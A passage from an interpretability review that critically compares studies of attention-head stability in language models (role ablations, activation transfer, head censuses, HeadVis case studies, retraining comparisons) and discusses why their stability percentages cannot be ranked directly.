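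The two orders also involve different prompts, because Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. For Qwen3-8B, that left 15,087 pairs with the facts first and 10,778 with the expression first. If a head's attention differs between the two sets, the cause may be which problems the model can solve rather than the order. A clean comparison would use only problems that the model solves in both orders.

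To check that the roles matter, the paper replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. For Qwen3-14B with the facts first, the results were:

| Heads replaced | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Random heads without a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
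| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

The labelled heads clearly matter more than random ones. But the paper's claim that fact-retrieval heads consistently matter at least as much as transmission heads does not hold for the top 8 or top 16 heads. The roles are also less distinct in the other model families. In Llama, replacing eight heads of any role had about as much effect as replacing more, and in Mistral, replacing even random heads did a lot of damage. The evidence for these functional roles therefore applies mostly to Qwen3.

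### A new task

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether a head's activation can carry a computation from one prompt to another. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, dates, times and properties of digits.

The study first switched off heads to find those that one kind of question depends on. It covered 18 combinations of model and question type, counting a control set of factual questions as a type. In 13 of them, switching off a set of five heads hurt performance on the target questions without much effect on the others.

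Removing the five selected heads from Qwen lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on time questions and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of question. Restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt's tokens undid 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head has a role in calculating with times.

Quirke then took the head's activation from a prompt about adding times and put it into a matching prompt about subtracting them. If the activation carried the operation, the model should have started to add. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209 nats, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the transfer had moved general context, not the instruction to add.

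He ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation type, and none gave a clean transfer. The method recovered known transferable states when the receiving prompt left the task open, so it can detect some of them. When the receiving prompt already specified a different operation, the only positive control was a small model trained for the purpose, and the control worked in one of three training runs. The negative results could therefore partly reflect a weak test.

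They also don't show that the heads have unstable roles. A previous-token head applies the same rule on every prompt, but its activation contains information about one particular previous token. Moving that activation to another prompt transfers this information but not the rule, which is in the head's weights. So an activation can fail to transfer even if the head works the same way on both prompts.

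### Heads that do several things

A head can keep its role only if it has one, and Oskin's census suggests that few heads in Mistral-7B do. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse, measured by the share of non-sink attention that goes to a head's largest operation.

This result depends on how finely one divides the operations. When Oskin merged his twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local heads, 159 mixed two families, and 674 combined local reading with attention to distant words. A head that splits its attention between the previous token and the seven tokens before that counts as doing two things under the twelve operations but only one under the four families.

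Labels based on a head's largest operation are unreliable for mixed heads. Suppose that on average 23% of a head's attention goes to one operation and 21% to another, and both shares vary independently from text to text with a standard deviation of 2 points. The second operation will then have the larger share on about 24% of texts, so the label changes even though the mixture hardly does. The shares describe such a head better than the name of its largest operation.

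*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work studied one of these heads because it helps the model track the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two tokens that make up a year and the parts of long words. For example, it attends from "776" to "1" in 1776 and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Testing the head only on prompts about line breaks would show a consistent role and miss the other two.

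Even among years, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986 when the team tried different years in a fixed prompt. This limit was not apparent from the examples.

Another head behaved consistently on one kind of sentence, but that result doesn't cover everything the head does. The team wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, when one of them is not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. On ordinary text, though, some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out.

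Like an induction head, this head can follow a fixed rule while its attention changes sharply with the wording. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had stored information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced this to 0.08. With 51 other African countries substituted, the median was 0.27. The head apparently responds to a country that doesn't fit the context.

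A head can appear in varied contexts and still do only one thing. One head that Luger and colleagues already knew to select answers to multiple-choice questions also appears in sentiment classification and dialogue. In each case it copies content that the model has marked as relevant. Their best guess is that this is a single general function, but they examined only a few examples.

### A new training run

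*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares models that have the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. It covers 26 configurations of GPT-style models, with 50 training runs per configuration for the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models and 5 per configuration for GPT-2 small.

Since head numbers are arbitrary, the study compares each head with every head in the same layer of another run. It computes the cosine similarity of the two attention matrices on each of 100 prompts, averages over the prompts, and keeps the score of the best match. The head's stability is the average of these scores over all other runs.

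In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The first and last layers were generally more stable than the middle ones. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly, but the pattern remained. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights at each step separately from the gradient update, made heads considerably more similar across runs.

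Stability also fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The study attributes this to more varied interactions between tokens, but the causal mask would produce part of the drop by itself. Compare a head that attends uniformly to all permitted tokens with one that attends only to the first token. With n tokens, the cosine similarity of their matrices is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

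The similarity score between the two heads is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The heads do completely different things, but they look quite similar on a short prompt because the mask leaves so few positions to attend to. Choosing the best of eight candidates raises the score further. A value of 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt length and how well unrelated heads would match.

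This kind of stability is independent of the kind in *Part 1*. A head could behave identically on every prompt but have no counterpart in another training run, or its attention could change with the prompt while every other run produces a head that changes in the same way.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Side by side, the figures look more comparable than they are:

| Study | Models | What changes | What the study compares | Result |
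|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | BERT large | random halves of the data | group assignments based on averages | 94% to 96% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | five Pythia models | words in a fixed copying task | role labels based on averages | 77% to 87% |
| Oskin | Mistral-7B | halves of a set of four novels | the top 16 reader heads | 13 of 16 |
| Chen and colleagues | four models | order of facts and expression | layers in which each part matters | same broad order |
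| Quirke | three models | requested computation | effect of a moved activation | no clean transfer |
| Luger and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5 | cities and countries in one sentence pattern | where one head attends most | 98% |
| *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* | 8-layer GPT-style model | random starting weights | similarity of best-matching heads | 0.70 to 1.0 by layer |

The same set of heads can score almost any percentage for stability, depending on the test. Suppose a cutoff separates two labels, and every head falls on its usual side on 80% of texts. If each head's values are normally distributed, its average over 500 texts is almost always on that side, so a test based on averages gives nearly 100%. Two single texts give the same label to 68% of heads, and all eight texts in a set like the one in *Part 1* give the same label to only 17%.

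Chance agreement also differs. In the largest Pythia model, 67.2% of heads are sink heads, and two sets of labels assigned at random with the observed frequencies would agree for 52% of heads. In the smallest model, the labels are more evenly divided and chance agreement is 31%. If 77% were the agreement between two draws, kappa would be 0.52 in the largest model and 0.67 in the smallest.

### Are patterns more stable than functions?

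These studies don't show that coarse attention patterns recur more reliably than functional roles. The groups based on attention distance are about 95% stable, but that figure comes from heavily averaged data. Many heads have several functions, though they may perform each one reliably. The failure of Quirke's activations to transfer isn't evidence of an unstable function.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that can perform the task almost as well as the whole model. They repeated the search on three draws of similar words. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet circuits from one draw worked about as well on words from another, with average accuracy for each model between 0.990 and 1.017 times the original.

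That comparison concerns whole circuits, and connections aren't attention patterns, so the results for individual heads are more relevant. Only 31% of heads in the largest model belong to the core that the search found for every range of word frequencies, but all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern do. Sink heads, which have the most common coarse pattern, are under-represented in the core of every model. The search favours induction heads because it selects connections that help with copying, but this is still a clear case of heads with a specific function recurring more consistently than heads with a coarse pattern.

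The retraining study doesn't support the proposed rule either, since attention patterns in the middle layers recur only partially. It also reports that in deeper layers, less stable heads tend to be more influential. That may mean important functions end up in different-looking heads, but the study compares attention matrices, not functions.

The general claim should therefore be replaced by a narrower, better-supported one: a head's *average* behaviour over many similar texts is fairly reproducible, but a role found on one narrow task may be only part of what the head does.

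A proper comparison of patterns with functions would need to measure both on the same heads and texts. For BERT base, one could compute each head's Fiedler value and its accuracy at linking direct objects to their verbs on the same 60 passages, then apply the variance decomposition to both. The two measures would need similar precision, however. A 256-token passage might contain ten direct objects, so the measured accuracy of a head that is right 87% of the time would have a standard error of about 11 points on each passage, whereas the Fiedler value uses the entire attention matrix. Unless one pools several passages or subtracts this sampling error, the function will look less stable simply because there are fewer chances to observe it.
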